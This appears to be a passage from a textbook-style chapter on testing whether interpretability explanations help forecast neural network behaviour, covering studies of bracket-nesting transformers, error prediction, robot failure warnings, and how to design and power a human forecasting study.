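A reader's list of feature effects usually gives each one as measured alone or averaged over many texts, so it may be wrong for a particular combination of features. Checking every pair is impractical, since 60 active features form 1,770 pairs. It makes more sense to add up the listed effects of the few features that matter most to the forecast, then remove those features all at once and compare the change in output with the sum. If the two disagree, as they would for "not" and "good", the explanation should describe the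 features together.

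## Forecasts of behaviour on inputs nobody has tried

In an intervention test, researchers alter a network and forecast the result. Most people who use a network never alter it, but they want to know what it will do with new inputs. In the strictest test of an explanation, researchers therefore build the explanation only from familiar inputs and use it to forecast the network's outputs on inputs of a different kind. Test scores on familiar inputs can't replace this evidence, because two networks can give the same outputs on all of those inputs and different outputs on new ones.

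### Two rules that fit the same examples

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained networks that differ in exactly this way. They taught 270 small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) to label strings of brackets "true" or "false". Let o(j) be the number of opening brackets among the first j, c(j) the number of closing ones, and n the length of the string. Two rules fit the training labels:

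- **Counting:** the string is true if o(n) = c(n).
- **Nesting:** the string is true if o(n) = c(n) and o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j.

Every familiar string satisfied both the counting rule and the nesting rule, or neither. For example, "(())" satisfies both and "(()" satisfies neither. The new strings satisfied only the counting rule. One is ")(", which has one bracket of each kind but closes a bracket before opening any. A model that uses the counting rule labels it true, and a model that checks nesting labels it false.

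The models had one, two or three layers and different strengths of weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small. They also differed in width and in random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training strings. All of them labelled at least 99% of the familiar test strings correctly.

The models disagreed widely on 1,000 new strings. Sixty-six labelled every string true, as the counting rule requires. Twenty-eight gave the nesting answer for at least 90% of the strings, but only three did so for all of them. Eighteen one-layer models followed neither rule and labelled a string true if its first bracket was an opening one. They can't have used this shortcut on familiar strings, because it would have mislabelled half of the false ones. In the most extreme cases, changing only the starting weights or the order of the training strings changed the share of nesting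 answers by more than 90 percentage points.

### Attention heads that track nesting

Each attention layer of a transformer has several heads, and each head gives every position a weight that determines how much information it takes from that position. These models produce their label at a marker after the last bracket, so Li and colleagues examined the weight each head gave each bracket at that marker.

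Li and colleagues call a position a violation if more brackets have closed than opened by that point. In "())(", the third position is a violation, because one bracket has opened and two have closed. A head tracks nesting on a string if its weights on the violations are all above some threshold and its weights on the other positions are all below it, or the reverse. They call a head *hierarchical* if it does this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both kinds of position.

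They forecast that a model with at least one hierarchical head would follow the nesting rule on the new strings. None of the one-layer models had such a head, and none learned the rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head gave the nesting answer for more than half of the new strings. But 32% of the models that did so had no hierarchical head, so the forecast missed them. Some models probably check nesting without any head that this method can detect, since earlier theoretical work showed that a transformer can do it with equal attention to all positions.

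### Comparison with the training recipe

Someone who knew only how a model was trained might forecast just as well, since nearly all the two-layer models avoided the counting rule. Li and colleagues therefore compared a forecast based on the hierarchical heads with one based on 15 numbers that summarise the attention weights without reference to nesting, and one based only on the training recipe (depth, width and weight decay). They scored each forecast by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, which is 0.5 for guessing.

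| Forecast based on | Random split of all models | Models from a recipe left out of the fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Summary of attention weights | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training recipe | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The recipe did best when the researchers fitted the forecasts on 150 randomly chosen models and tested them on the other 120. Its performance fell almost to chance when they fitted the forecasts without the 30 models that shared one combination of depth and weight decay, then tested them on those 30.

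The score of 0.54 was almost inevitable because the 30 models in a left-out group differ only in width and random seed, and Li and colleagues had found that width made no significant difference. A forecaster who knows only the recipe has no basis for ranking these models, however well the recipe forecasts their average behaviour. The test shows that the networks' internals can distinguish models that the recipe can't, which matters to someone who wants to know what one particular model learned. It doesn't show that recipes are useless for new settings.

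The summary of attention weights did slightly better than the heads in both tests. The heads' advantage is that a person can understand why they might indicate nesting, while a classifier fitted to 15 numbers explains little.

### The same test on English sentences

Li and colleagues repeated the test on 79 language models with about 19 million parameters each. The models turned statements into yes-or-no questions. For example, "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" In the training sentences, moving the first auxiliary verb gave the same question as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules gave different questions for the new sentences. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the main-clause rule gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", and the first-auxiliary rule gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

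The researchers looked in the first three layers of each model for an attention head that gave more than 0.2 of its attention to the main-clause auxiliary on at least 80% of the familiar sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 had one, and the researchers predicted that these would follow the main-clause rule. The prediction was right for 76% of the 59, and those models made up 85% of all the models that followed the rule.

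By those figures, about 53 of the 79 models followed the main-clause rule. Forecasting this rule for every model would have been right 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for a forecast from the heads, a gain of four models. Models with the head followed the rule more closely on average, and the difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007), but knowing whether a model has the head improves the forecast for that model only a little.

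### Heads that forecast a rule and work against it

Li and colleagues tested whether the bracket models used their hierarchical heads by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions and then retesting the models. The result depended on the kind of hierarchical head. *Violation-detecting* heads always attend mostly to violations. *Sign-matching* heads attend to violations only when the whole string closes more brackets than it opens, and otherwise attend to the other positions.

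Violation-detecting heads and sign-matching heads were associated with the nesting rule about equally strongly. When attention patterns were removed, however, models with violation-detecting heads followed the rule less, and models with sign-matching heads followed it more. Changing one head at a time, or replacing each head's attention with its average pattern, led to the same conclusion.

The string "())(" suggests why a sign-matching head might work against nesting. It ends with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so the head attends to the first, second and fourth positions and neglects the third, which is the only position that shows the nesting is broken. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads either are a by-product of learning to nest or malfunction on the new strings.

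According to the paper's appendix, however, the reversal appears when the researchers classify heads by what they do on the new strings. When they classified heads by what they do on familiar strings, as a true forecast requires, removing either kind tended to make the models follow nesting less. One reason may be that a quarter of the heads that matched signs on familiar strings switched to attending to violations on the new ones. The heads that a forecaster would pick out in advance therefore seem, on average, to support the rule they would be used to predict.

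In the English models, removing the heads changed accuracy on the new sentences by less than one percentage point on average. The heads could be used to some extent to predict the rule, even though they neither supported nor suppressed it. Li and colleagues describe the reversal in the bracket models as proof that such cases exist, not as a general result.

The experiment also showed a weakness of intervention tests. Removing the attention patterns had large effects on the new strings but lowered accuracy on familiar ones by only 0.6% on average. The two effects were only weakly correlated across models (ρ = 0.24). A researcher who tested the heads only on familiar strings might have concluded that they hardly matter. The models may contain backup parts that compensate on familiar strings but not on new ones.

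### Whether a forecast needs a cause

Many interpretability researchers hold that an explanation must identify what causes the output, and they test a proposed cause by changing it. Li and colleagues argue that reliable forecasts are a worthwhile goal in themselves. They compare their method to genetic studies that link red hair to a different response to painkillers without editing any genes. They add that changing one part of a complicated network may disturb other parts, so tests that rely on such changes can also mislead.

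The strongest reason to prefer causes to markers is that a marker predicts behaviour only while something keeps the two correlated. In the bracket models, training that produced nesting usually produced hierarchical heads as well, but this link can fail in networks with a different design. Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older type of network that has no such heads, and every one gave the nesting answer for more than 60% of the new strings. Someone who took the absence of hierarchical heads as a sign of counting would have been wrong about all of them.

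The kind of explanation needed also depends on how the forecast will be used. A user deciding whether to trust a bracket model on new strings needs only a marker that predicts its behaviour. A developer trying to change the model's rule needs to know the cause, because removing a head that signals nesting could make the model nest more.

### Forecasting errors from causes

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) directly compared causal and non-causal evidence in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. The forecaster knows a model's answer to a question and has to predict whether it is correct. Most of the answers came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters.

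One task is to decide whether an item's price lies between two others. Earlier research had found that a language model solves it by checking the price against the lower limit and against the upper limit, then answering "yes" if it passes both checks. Huang and colleagues located such intermediate results in the model's activations by copying part of the activations from one question into another:

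r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_src

Here r_base and r_src are the activations for the two questions, and Q selects the part to copy. The method adjusts Q until copying that part changes the model's answer as the description of its mechanism implies. For example, if the part holds the answer to "is it below the upper limit?", copying "no" into a question whose answer is "yes" should change the answer to "no".

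Their main forecasting method, *counterfactual simulation*, then works in three steps:

1. Run the model on the new question and record the located part of its activations.
2. Copy that part into several familiar questions that the model answers correctly.
3. Count how often the model gives the answer that the copied result should produce. The higher the count, the likelier it is that the model answered the new question correctly.

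The method assumes that a result the model has computed properly should work in any question. If an unfamiliar currency sign disrupted the check, the copied activations should lead to inconsistent answers.

The researchers located the intermediate results using only familiar questions. They then changed the questions in ways that should not affect the right answer but lowered the model's accuracy, such as adding spelling mistakes. Each test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. They compared counterfactual simulation with the model's own confidence and with *probes*, simple classifiers trained to recognise wrong answers from activations. The table gives AUROC for five of the ten changes. For the confidence score, it shows only the best of the four versions they tried.

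| Change to the questions | Model's confidence | Probe at the end of the prompt | Probe at the causal location | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in lira instead of dollars | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
| Names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.997 |
| Different worked examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| Distracting text in exam questions | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
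| Reworded instructions | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on these five changes and on three of the other five. Part of its advantage comes from using the causal location. Over all ten changes, the probe at that location averaged 0.78 and the one at the end of the prompt averaged 0.71. The two probes did about equally well on the exam questions and the instruction task, where the two locations are mostly the same. The rest of the advantage comes from the method itself, which runs the model many times for each forecast.

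The approach works best where people already know the mechanism. The exam questions cover subjects from abstract algebra to international law, and the only known mechanism they share is the multiple-choice format. On the familiar version of these questions, the model's confidence predicted its errors slightly better than counterfactual simulation did (0.810 against 0.785).

Some activations in early layers forecast errors poorly even though they had a strong causal effect on the answer. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these activations correctly whether or not it goes on to make a mistake.

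### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Li and colleagues forecast which rule a whole model would follow, and they could compare many models trained in similar ways. Huang and colleagues forecast individual answers, mostly within a single model. Knowing whether the model has a particular head doesn't help forecast those answers, because that fact is the same for every question. The forecaster needs something that varies between questions, and an intermediate step in the calculation of the answer is an obvious candidate.

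Huang and colleagues changed details of the input that a sound method would ignore, so they could check whether the model was still using a known mechanism. In the bracket study, the training data left open how the model should treat the new strings, so a mechanism that researchers had confirmed on familiar strings might not determine the outcome.

The results are compatible. Li and colleagues did not compare forecasts from their heads with forecasts from heads chosen for their causal effects, so their study doesn't show that markers are better than causes. Huang and colleagues found that non-causal activations were also useful. When they changed the worked examples, a probe that used only activations outside the causal location still reached 0.837. Known causes gave better forecasts in most of their tests, but markers can still help when nobody has found the causes.

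### Surprising failures that researchers predicted and confirmed

An explanation can also lead researchers to an input they would not otherwise have tried. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, used this approach to find out what the image classifier ResNet-50 associates with a class. They used an image generator to produce small patches and adjusted the patches until the classifier mislabelled photographs containing them.

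Patches that made the classifier label bees as flies showed coloured balls. The researchers guessed that coloured circles next to a bee lead the classifier to answer "fly", so they looked for a real object with coloured circles. When they pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee, the classifier went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly".

This forecast could have failed, because the generated patches might have worked through a pattern too subtle for people to notice, and then the traffic light would have had no effect. But Casper and colleagues selected which composites to publish. They show four kinds, and for each kind they display the six of 50 photographs on which the change was largest. For three of the kinds, they also tried up to ten natural pictures to paste in, and they don't report in the main text how many of those failed.

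A striking result is weaker evidence if it came after many attempts. If an arbitrary object had a 20% chance of producing a striking result, ten attempts would produce at least one 89% of the time. Casper and colleagues, who call their evaluation a proof of concept, report that natural pictures rarely fool the classifier when pasted into random photographs. Even pasting in pictures of the target class raised the classifier's average confidence in that class to only 0.24%. But bees and flies look alike, so this pair may be easier to confuse. A better control would be to paste ten unrelated objects into the same 50 bee photographs and report every result.

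Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found a failure by studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 language model from Anthropic, predicts line breaks. In text with lines of limited width, the model has to predict a line break when the next word will not fit. It receives no information about how the page looks, so it has to estimate how many characters the current line has, compare that with the width of earlier lines, and allow for the length of the next word.

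Some of the heads involved attend from each line break to the previous one. On other kinds of text, the researchers found that these heads sometimes attended to the string "@@" instead. In records of code changes, this string separates pieces of information, and the count may need to start there. The researchers reasoned that "@@" in ordinary prose would disrupt the model's estimate.

The researchers tested this on a passage about aluminium with lines of at most 50 characters. The word "aluminum" would have brought the last line to 51 characters, and the model gave a line break a probability of 0.79. After the researchers inserted "@@" without changing the line lengths, a line break was no longer the most likely continuation, and the heads also attended to the inserted string. The insertion also misled the model when they asked it directly which of two pieces of text was shorter.

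Many other strings might have had the same effect, so the researchers inserted 180 different pairs of characters in the same places. Most pairs lowered the probability of a line break only moderately, and a line break usually remained the most likely prediction. A few disrupted the prediction badly, and most of these looked like code or separators. Pairs that drew more of the heads' attention tended to have larger effects.

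This is better evidence than the traffic light, because the 180 pairs show how unusual the effect is. However, only the effect of "@@" was forecast from the heads' behaviour on other text. For the other pairs, the researchers measured attention and the effect in the same passage. The main test used only one passage, so the results don't show how often a stray "@@" would cause errors in ordinary documents.

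### Forecasting the effects of training

Developers would also like to forecast how training on new data will change a model. Persona vectors, the directions for traits such as empathy that Karny and colleagues used to score system prompts, might help. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes them as a way to monitor a model's traits and suppress unwanted ones that further training has introduced.

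To forecast a shift instead of correcting it, a developer would have to use the vector before training. For example, they could measure how strongly the responses in a training set point in the direction of sycophancy, write down how much more sycophantic they expect the model to become, and then train it. People or another model would have to rate how sycophantic the trained model's conversations are. If the developer used the same vector both to make the forecast and to measure the outcome, the test would have the same flaw as Karny and colleagues' study, which used a score from inside the network instead of measuring the chatbot's behaviour.

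### Warning that a robot will fail

Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, tried to forecast failures of OpenVLA-7B, a network that controls a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. In a simulator, they ran it 50 times on each of ten household tasks, such as putting a book in a desk organiser. It succeeded in 51.6% of the 500 runs. They set aside 95 runs for testing and trained a simple classifier on the rest to predict failure from the network's activations over the previous 40 steps.

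Raw activations and the features of a sparse autoencoder worked about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.81 on the test runs. But a forecast made after the robot has knocked over the pot is of little use, so Rogers and colleagues estimated a point of no return for each failed run. They restored the simulator to many moments in the run and let the network continue four times from each one, with some randomness in its actions. The point of no return is the first of these moments for which every attempt started then or later failed. Before that point, the AUROC was 0.71 for the features and 0.65 for the raw activations.

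Much of this could come from recognising the task. The network put a book away in 80% of attempts but put two moka pots on a stove in only 12%. Across all 500 runs, a forecaster who knew only each task's success rate would have had an AUROC of about 0.70. That is only roughly comparable with the 0.71, which comes from a smaller set of runs, but it shows that the study needed a baseline based on the task alone. The researchers' baseline always predicted the more common outcome at each moment, so it can't rule out this explanation.

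A user would also need to choose the predicted probability of failure that triggers an alarm. The table shows how often successful runs set off an alarm and how often failed runs set one off before the point of no return.

| Alarm threshold | False alarms in successful runs | Failures with a timely alarm | Typical warning before the point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
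| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

At the middle threshold, a robot that fails about half the time would give roughly two timely alarms for each false one. If the other rates stayed the same, a robot that fails in 5% of runs would give about nine false alarms for each timely one.

The researchers also looked for single features that indicate success or failure, using the 30 runs in which each feature was most active. For three of the five features most associated with failure, all 30 runs came from the moka-pot task and one run succeeded. If a feature merely responded to that task, we would expect three or four successes in 30 runs, so these features may predict failure little better than knowing the task does. Feature 480 is more interesting because 29 of its top 30 runs failed and they came from four different tasks.

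A model that can interpret video described what was happening when each feature became strongly active, and a second model used the description to predict which unseen clips activated that feature. The average AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.58 when the researchers used descriptions of other features instead. Rogers and colleagues regard the features as markers of failures and did not change any of them to test whether they cause failures.

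All of the test runs came from the same ten tasks as the training runs, so the study doesn't show that the warnings would work on a new task. Feature 480 is a reason to doubt that they would. In the two moka-pot tasks, its descriptions were of an arm reaching for a pot without lifting it. In another task, it was active while the arm moved a mug towards an open microwave, which is normal progress. Someone who had learned from the moka-pot tasks that this feature signals a stalled grasp could have stopped the robot unnecessarily.

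## How to design a test that could show an explanation does not help

Most research on explanations could not have shown that an explanation is useless, because nobody asked people to use it. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports a keyword search of 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 128 (0.7%) included an evaluation with people. The real share may be higher, since the search would miss studies that use other terms. When researchers did run such tests and found a gain near zero, they often could not tell which of several possible causes was responsible.

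An invented study shows how to do better. Suppose that a team finds a feature in a chatbot and describes it like this: "Responds to mentions of short walking distances. When it is active, the model tends to recommend walking." The team claims that people who read this will be better at forecasting the chatbot's travel advice. To test the claim, the team would:

1. name the behaviour that people have to forecast;
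2. write down the plan and the expected result before collecting any forecasts;
3. choose new questions, including unfamiliar kinds and ones that the model gets wrong;
4. assign people at random to the description or to a comparison group;
5. score both accuracy and calibration;
6. report the differences between groups with their uncertainty.

### Fixing the claim in advance

The behaviour to predict is the chatbot's answer, "walk" or "drive", to a question about one errand. The team asks the chatbot each question 11 times and counts the more common answer as its output, because its answer may vary between runs. The team also records the exact model version and settings, since companies sometimes change a model without changing its name.

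Next the team preregisters the study, which means publishing the hypotheses, methods and analysis plan before collecting data. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, explains why psychologists took up this practice. In a large replication project from 2015, 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. Preregistered studies have since tended to report smaller effects and more null results. Preregistration may have caused this by curbing selective reporting, but researchers who choose to preregister may also be more careful in other ways.

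Vaccaro argues that experiments with language models need preregistration even more, because trying another version takes seconds and costs pennies. She ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull later estimates towards it. The versions differed in things like the model, the system prompt and the treatment of outliers. Depending on the version, a researcher could have reported strong anchoring, no anchoring or the opposite effect.

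The hypothetical team faces the same temptation if it tries out wordings of its description on a language model before recruiting people. With the usual 5% threshold, a useless description has a 2.5% chance of seeming to help by luck. If the team tries 20 wordings, the chance that at least one seems to help is about 40%. Vaccaro's template therefore calls for researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried, along with the exact final prompts. Nobody can check that this disclosure is complete, so the team should also run the real test on questions and people that it did not use to choose the wording.

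The team has to specify in its plan which result would count against the description. It decides that 8 percentage points is the smallest worthwhile gain over no explanation, and that it will call the description unhelpful if the data rule out a gain that large.

### Choosing the questions

One member of the team writes the description. Another writes several hundred test questions, keeps them secret from the first, runs the chatbot on them and picks 50 of each kind in this table, 200 in total.

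| | Chatbot answers "walk" | Chatbot answers "drive" |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | Buying a coffee 200 metres away | Bringing home a sofa from a shop 4 kilometres away |
| Answer is wrong | Washing the car 100 metres away | Collecting your only car from a garage 3 kilometres away |

Using equal numbers of the model's right and wrong answers, as Hase and Bansal did, limits simple guessing rules to 50% accuracy. The team reports the gain separately for right and wrong answers, then averages the two gains, weighted by how often the model is right or wrong in ordinary use.

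Half of the questions resemble the texts used to write the description. The other half involve new errands, give distances as minutes on foot or as "just round the corner", or are buried in long messages. The result can depend on the type of input. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of models' behaviour in realistic transcripts, with five language models as predictors. Explanations by two Qwen models did not help the predictors, whereas Mayne and colleagues found gains on short records about patients and employees. After further training, the Qwen models' explanations helped the weak predictors but misled the strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. The invented study therefore has to be able to detect harm as well as help.

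Some questions should have different answers under the description and under rival descriptions that fit the familiar texts equally well. For example, a feature described as responding to short distances may actually respond to small numbers. It would then be active on "3 kilometres" and inactive on "900 metres", the opposite of what the description implies.

Before recruiting participants, the team can write a program that applies the description literally, answering "walk" for every distance below some cutoff, and test it on a separate set of questions. If the program matches the chatbot's answers only 60% of the time, careful readers are unlikely to do much better by following the description.

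### Five comparison groups

Each person joins one group, has five minutes with that group's material, and then predicts the chatbot's answers to 20 of the 200 questions, five from each cell of the table above.

| Comparison group | Material | What the comparison rules out if the description group does better |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | A page about chatbots in general | People could already forecast the answers this well |
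| Examples only | Twenty questions with the chatbot's answers | Seeing some of the chatbot's behaviour is enough |
| Convincing but wrong | "Responds to mentions of bad weather. When it is active, the model tends to recommend driving." | Any confident explanation would have had the same effect |
| Leaked answers | The chatbot's usual answer for each familiar errand, with no distances | The gain comes from answers that the text gives away |
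| Querying | The chatbot itself, for any questions people like | People would do as well by trying the model |

The wrong explanation given to the control group should match the real one in length and style, and the team should check in a pilot that people find it equally convincing. People who believe the wrong explanation may predict the network's behavior less accurately than people with no explanation. Better predictions with the real explanation than with the wrong one are therefore weak evidence that the real one helps, unless people also predict better with it than with no explanation.

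A gentler version of this control is a *placebic* explanation, which looks like an explanation but contains no useful information. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) says such controls are relatively rare in research on explainable AI. It describes one study in which placebic explanations increased trust when people thought a human had written them, but not when people thought a machine had. The team should therefore tell every group that reads a text the same thing about its author.

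In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people solved puzzles with either placebic explanations, which give no useful information, or informative ones. Both groups were about equally satisfied with their explanations, but the group with informative explanations scored significantly higher.

Leaked answers are a problem whenever a description quotes examples, as the replication of ConSim showed with class names. In the invented study, the leaked list covers only familiar errands, so if the description group does better on the shifted questions than the group without an explanation, leaked answers can't be the reason.

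Comparison with the querying group shows whether the description is worth the time it takes to read. Bilodeau and colleagues' proofs suggest that querying will be hard to beat when people know which inputs to try. Even if querying works better, the description may be useful to someone who can't run the model. Testing whether the description adds anything to examples would require another group that gets both.

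The invented team should explicitly tell people to predict the robot's answer rather than give their own, as *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* did. The language models that made predictions in that study could also conclude that an answer was impossible to infer. Before seeing explanations, the weaker of the two was right on only 40.5% of one type of question, which is worse than guessing. Explanations raised its overall accuracy by about 30 points and the stronger model's by about 15, but some of this gain may have come from the models guessing more often. In the invented study, everyone therefore has to answer every question and give their confidence separately.

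### How many people

The number of forecasts each group needs depends on the gain that the team wants to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct forecasts in the two groups, the standard approximation is

n = (z_α + z_β)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The number z_α is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z_β is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it is real. To detect a rise from 60% to 68%, each group needs

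n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.24 + 0.2176) / 0.08² ≈ 560 forecasts

This assumes that the forecasts are independent, but one person's 20 forecasts tend to resemble each other, because some people are better at the task than others. The usual correction multiplies n by the *design effect*:

DE = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of forecasts per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. Each group needs about 1,092 forecasts, or 55 people, which makes 330 people across all six groups.

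The formula comes from trials that assign whole classes of students to a treatment. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* says that most correlations in practice lie between 0 and 0.20. That is only a rough guide to how much one person's forecasts resemble each other, so the team should estimate ρ in a pilot. The answer makes a large difference:

| Correlation ρ | Design effect | People per group |
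|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 28 |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 55 |
| 0.10 | 2.9 | 82 |
| 0.20 | 4.8 | 135 |

Asking each person more questions reduces the number of people needed, but less than proportionally. With 40 questions each and ρ = 0.05, the team would still need 42 people per group.

The questions are a sample too. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018) point out in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* that most power formulas do not cover studies in which a sample of people responds to a sample of items. Suppose the gain from the description varies across questions with a standard deviation of 20 points. If everyone answered the same 20 questions, the average gain would have a standard error of at least 4.5 points, however many people took part. With 200 questions, the error from sampling questions would fall to 1.4 points.

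Few studies of explanations include a power analysis. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) reviewed 220 user studies published between 2012 and 2022. Of the 126 purely quantitative studies, 111 (88%) reported no power analysis. Studies that justified their sample size in some way tended to have larger samples.

### Scoring and reporting

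People state a probability with each forecast, so the team can compute the Brier score as well as accuracy. The table gives invented results for groups of 55. For simplicity, everyone in a group always states the same confidence. The last column gives the description group's lead in accuracy with a 95% interval, which accounts for the design effect but not for the variation between questions.

| Group | Correct | Confidence | Brier score | Lead of the description group |
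|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 68% | 80% | 0.232 | |
| No explanation | 60% | 70% | 0.250 | 8 points (2.4 to 13.6) |
| Examples only | 65% | 72% | 0.232 | 3 points (−2.5 to 8.5) |
| Convincing but wrong | 55% | 80% | 0.310 | 13 points (7.4 to 18.6) |
| Leaked answers | 61% | 70% | 0.246 | 7 points (1.4 to 12.6) |
| Querying | 69% | 74% | 0.216 | −1 point (−6.4 to 4.4) |

The description helps compared with no explanation, and it helps because of its information about the chatbot, since neither the wrong text nor the leaked answers worked as well. But this study can't show whether it is better than 20 examples, and the description's readers were overconfident, which cancels their lead over the examples group on the Brier score. People who spent five minutes with the chatbot had the best score.

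Suppose instead that the description group had scored 61%, one point more than the group with no explanation. The difference would not be statistically significant, but a useful description tested on too few people could produce the same result. Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests* that researchers often wrongly conclude from a non-significant result that there is no effect. He recommends choosing in advance the smallest effect that matters and testing whether the data exclude it. With 55 people per group, the 90% confidence interval for the one-point lead runs from about −3.8 to 5.8 points. Its upper end is below 8 points, the smallest lead that matters, so the team can conclude that the description does not help enough to matter.

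The planned sample is large enough to give the study about an 86% chance of excluding a gain of 8 points if the description has no effect. An 80% chance of excluding a gain of 4 points would require about 180 people per group.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how hard it is to show that an explanation is useless. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote explanations of a model that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use, then acted as readers. In one task, they judged which of four size ranges the forecasting model's error fell into. They were right 41.7% of the time with the SHAP scores and accuracy figures, and 39.2% of the time when they also read the written explanation.

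The researchers conclude that the explanations do not improve accuracy on this or any of their other four tasks. But for the comparison above, the 95% interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.47 to 1.48, which is compatible with anything from a fall in accuracy of about 16 points to a rise of about 10. They had also specified a range of effects that they would treat as practically zero, and required 95% of the probability to fall inside it. When they compared readers who had everything with readers who had only the basic data on this task, only 34.8% did. The experiment found no benefit, but by the researchers' own standard it did not show that there was none. Their finding that confidence rose when a text was present, whatever the text contained, is more useful for the invented study.

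The team's report also needs details that let others judge the study. *OpenHEXAI* (Ma, Lai and colleagues, 2024) offers a checklist for experiments with people that covers preregistration, who could take part, attention checks, changes after the pilot, rejected interface designs, pay, and any participants left out of the analysis. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) adds the number of people in each group and the exact statistical test. AI evaluation lacks a common reporting standard for studies of how much a system helps people, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risks from AI. It points to guidelines for clinical trials such as CONSORT.

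The report should also say whom the result covers. Peters and Carman found that 68% of the 220 papers drew conclusions about people or users in general, and most of those papers gave no reason for their sample size. If the invented team recruits crowd workers in one country, it has tested the description only with those workers and on one version of one chatbot.

### Three criteria for interpretability claims

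Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretability could become a way of evaluating models, alongside benchmark scores, if its claims met three scientific standards:

- **Falsifiable:** a targeted test or intervention could in principle prove the claim wrong.
- **Reproducible:** the method finds the same mechanism each time, and the interpretation survives changes to the inputs.
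- **Predictive:** the claim says what should happen under stated conditions, so that researchers can check it against cases they have not yet seen.

Their main example is a model that uses the masculine word for "doctor" when it translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. Suppose one neuron causes this choice, and that in the training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors. "Doctor" and "male" then describe the neuron equally well, but only the first would show that the model infers gender from profession. Testing the neuron on sentences about female doctors would distinguish the two descriptions.

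Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods and find that none meets all three standards. They rate sparse autoencoders "maybe" on falsifiability and prediction and fail them on reproducibility, partly because autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features. They fail attention on all three, which is harsh given that Li and colleagues used attention heads to predict, with some success, which rule a network would follow on new strings. Theirs is a position paper with no new experiments, and it gives little argument for some of these ratings. The line between prediction and reproducibility is also unclear. In one passage an interpretation must hold on unfamiliar inputs to be reproducible, but in another both readings of the doctor neuron count as reproducible although they disagree about such inputs.

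The invented study is falsifiable because the team has said in advance which result would count against its claim that the description helps. But people's forecasts can't test the description's other claim, that the feature makes the chatbot recommend walking. To test that, the team also needs to predict that removing the feature while the chatbot answers questions about nearby car washes will raise the probability of "drive" more than removing a random feature does, and then run the intervention.

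The team has not yet shown that its result is reproducible. To do so, it would have to train the autoencoder again from different random starting points, check whether a similar feature appears, have someone else describe it, and repeat the forecasts with new people and questions. If the feature did not reappear, the original description could still help people predict what the chatbot will do, but the team would have less reason to think the feature was a stable part of the chatbot's mechanism.

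The shifted questions test whether the description helps people predict the chatbot's answers, but the description is too vague for this test because it doesn't say what counts as a "short" distance. For an errand 1 kilometre away, one reader could predict "walk" and another "drive", and both would be following the description, so neither answer from the chatbot could count against it. Before preregistering the study, the team should add the distance at which it expects the chatbot to switch from "walk" to "drive", such as 800 metres.
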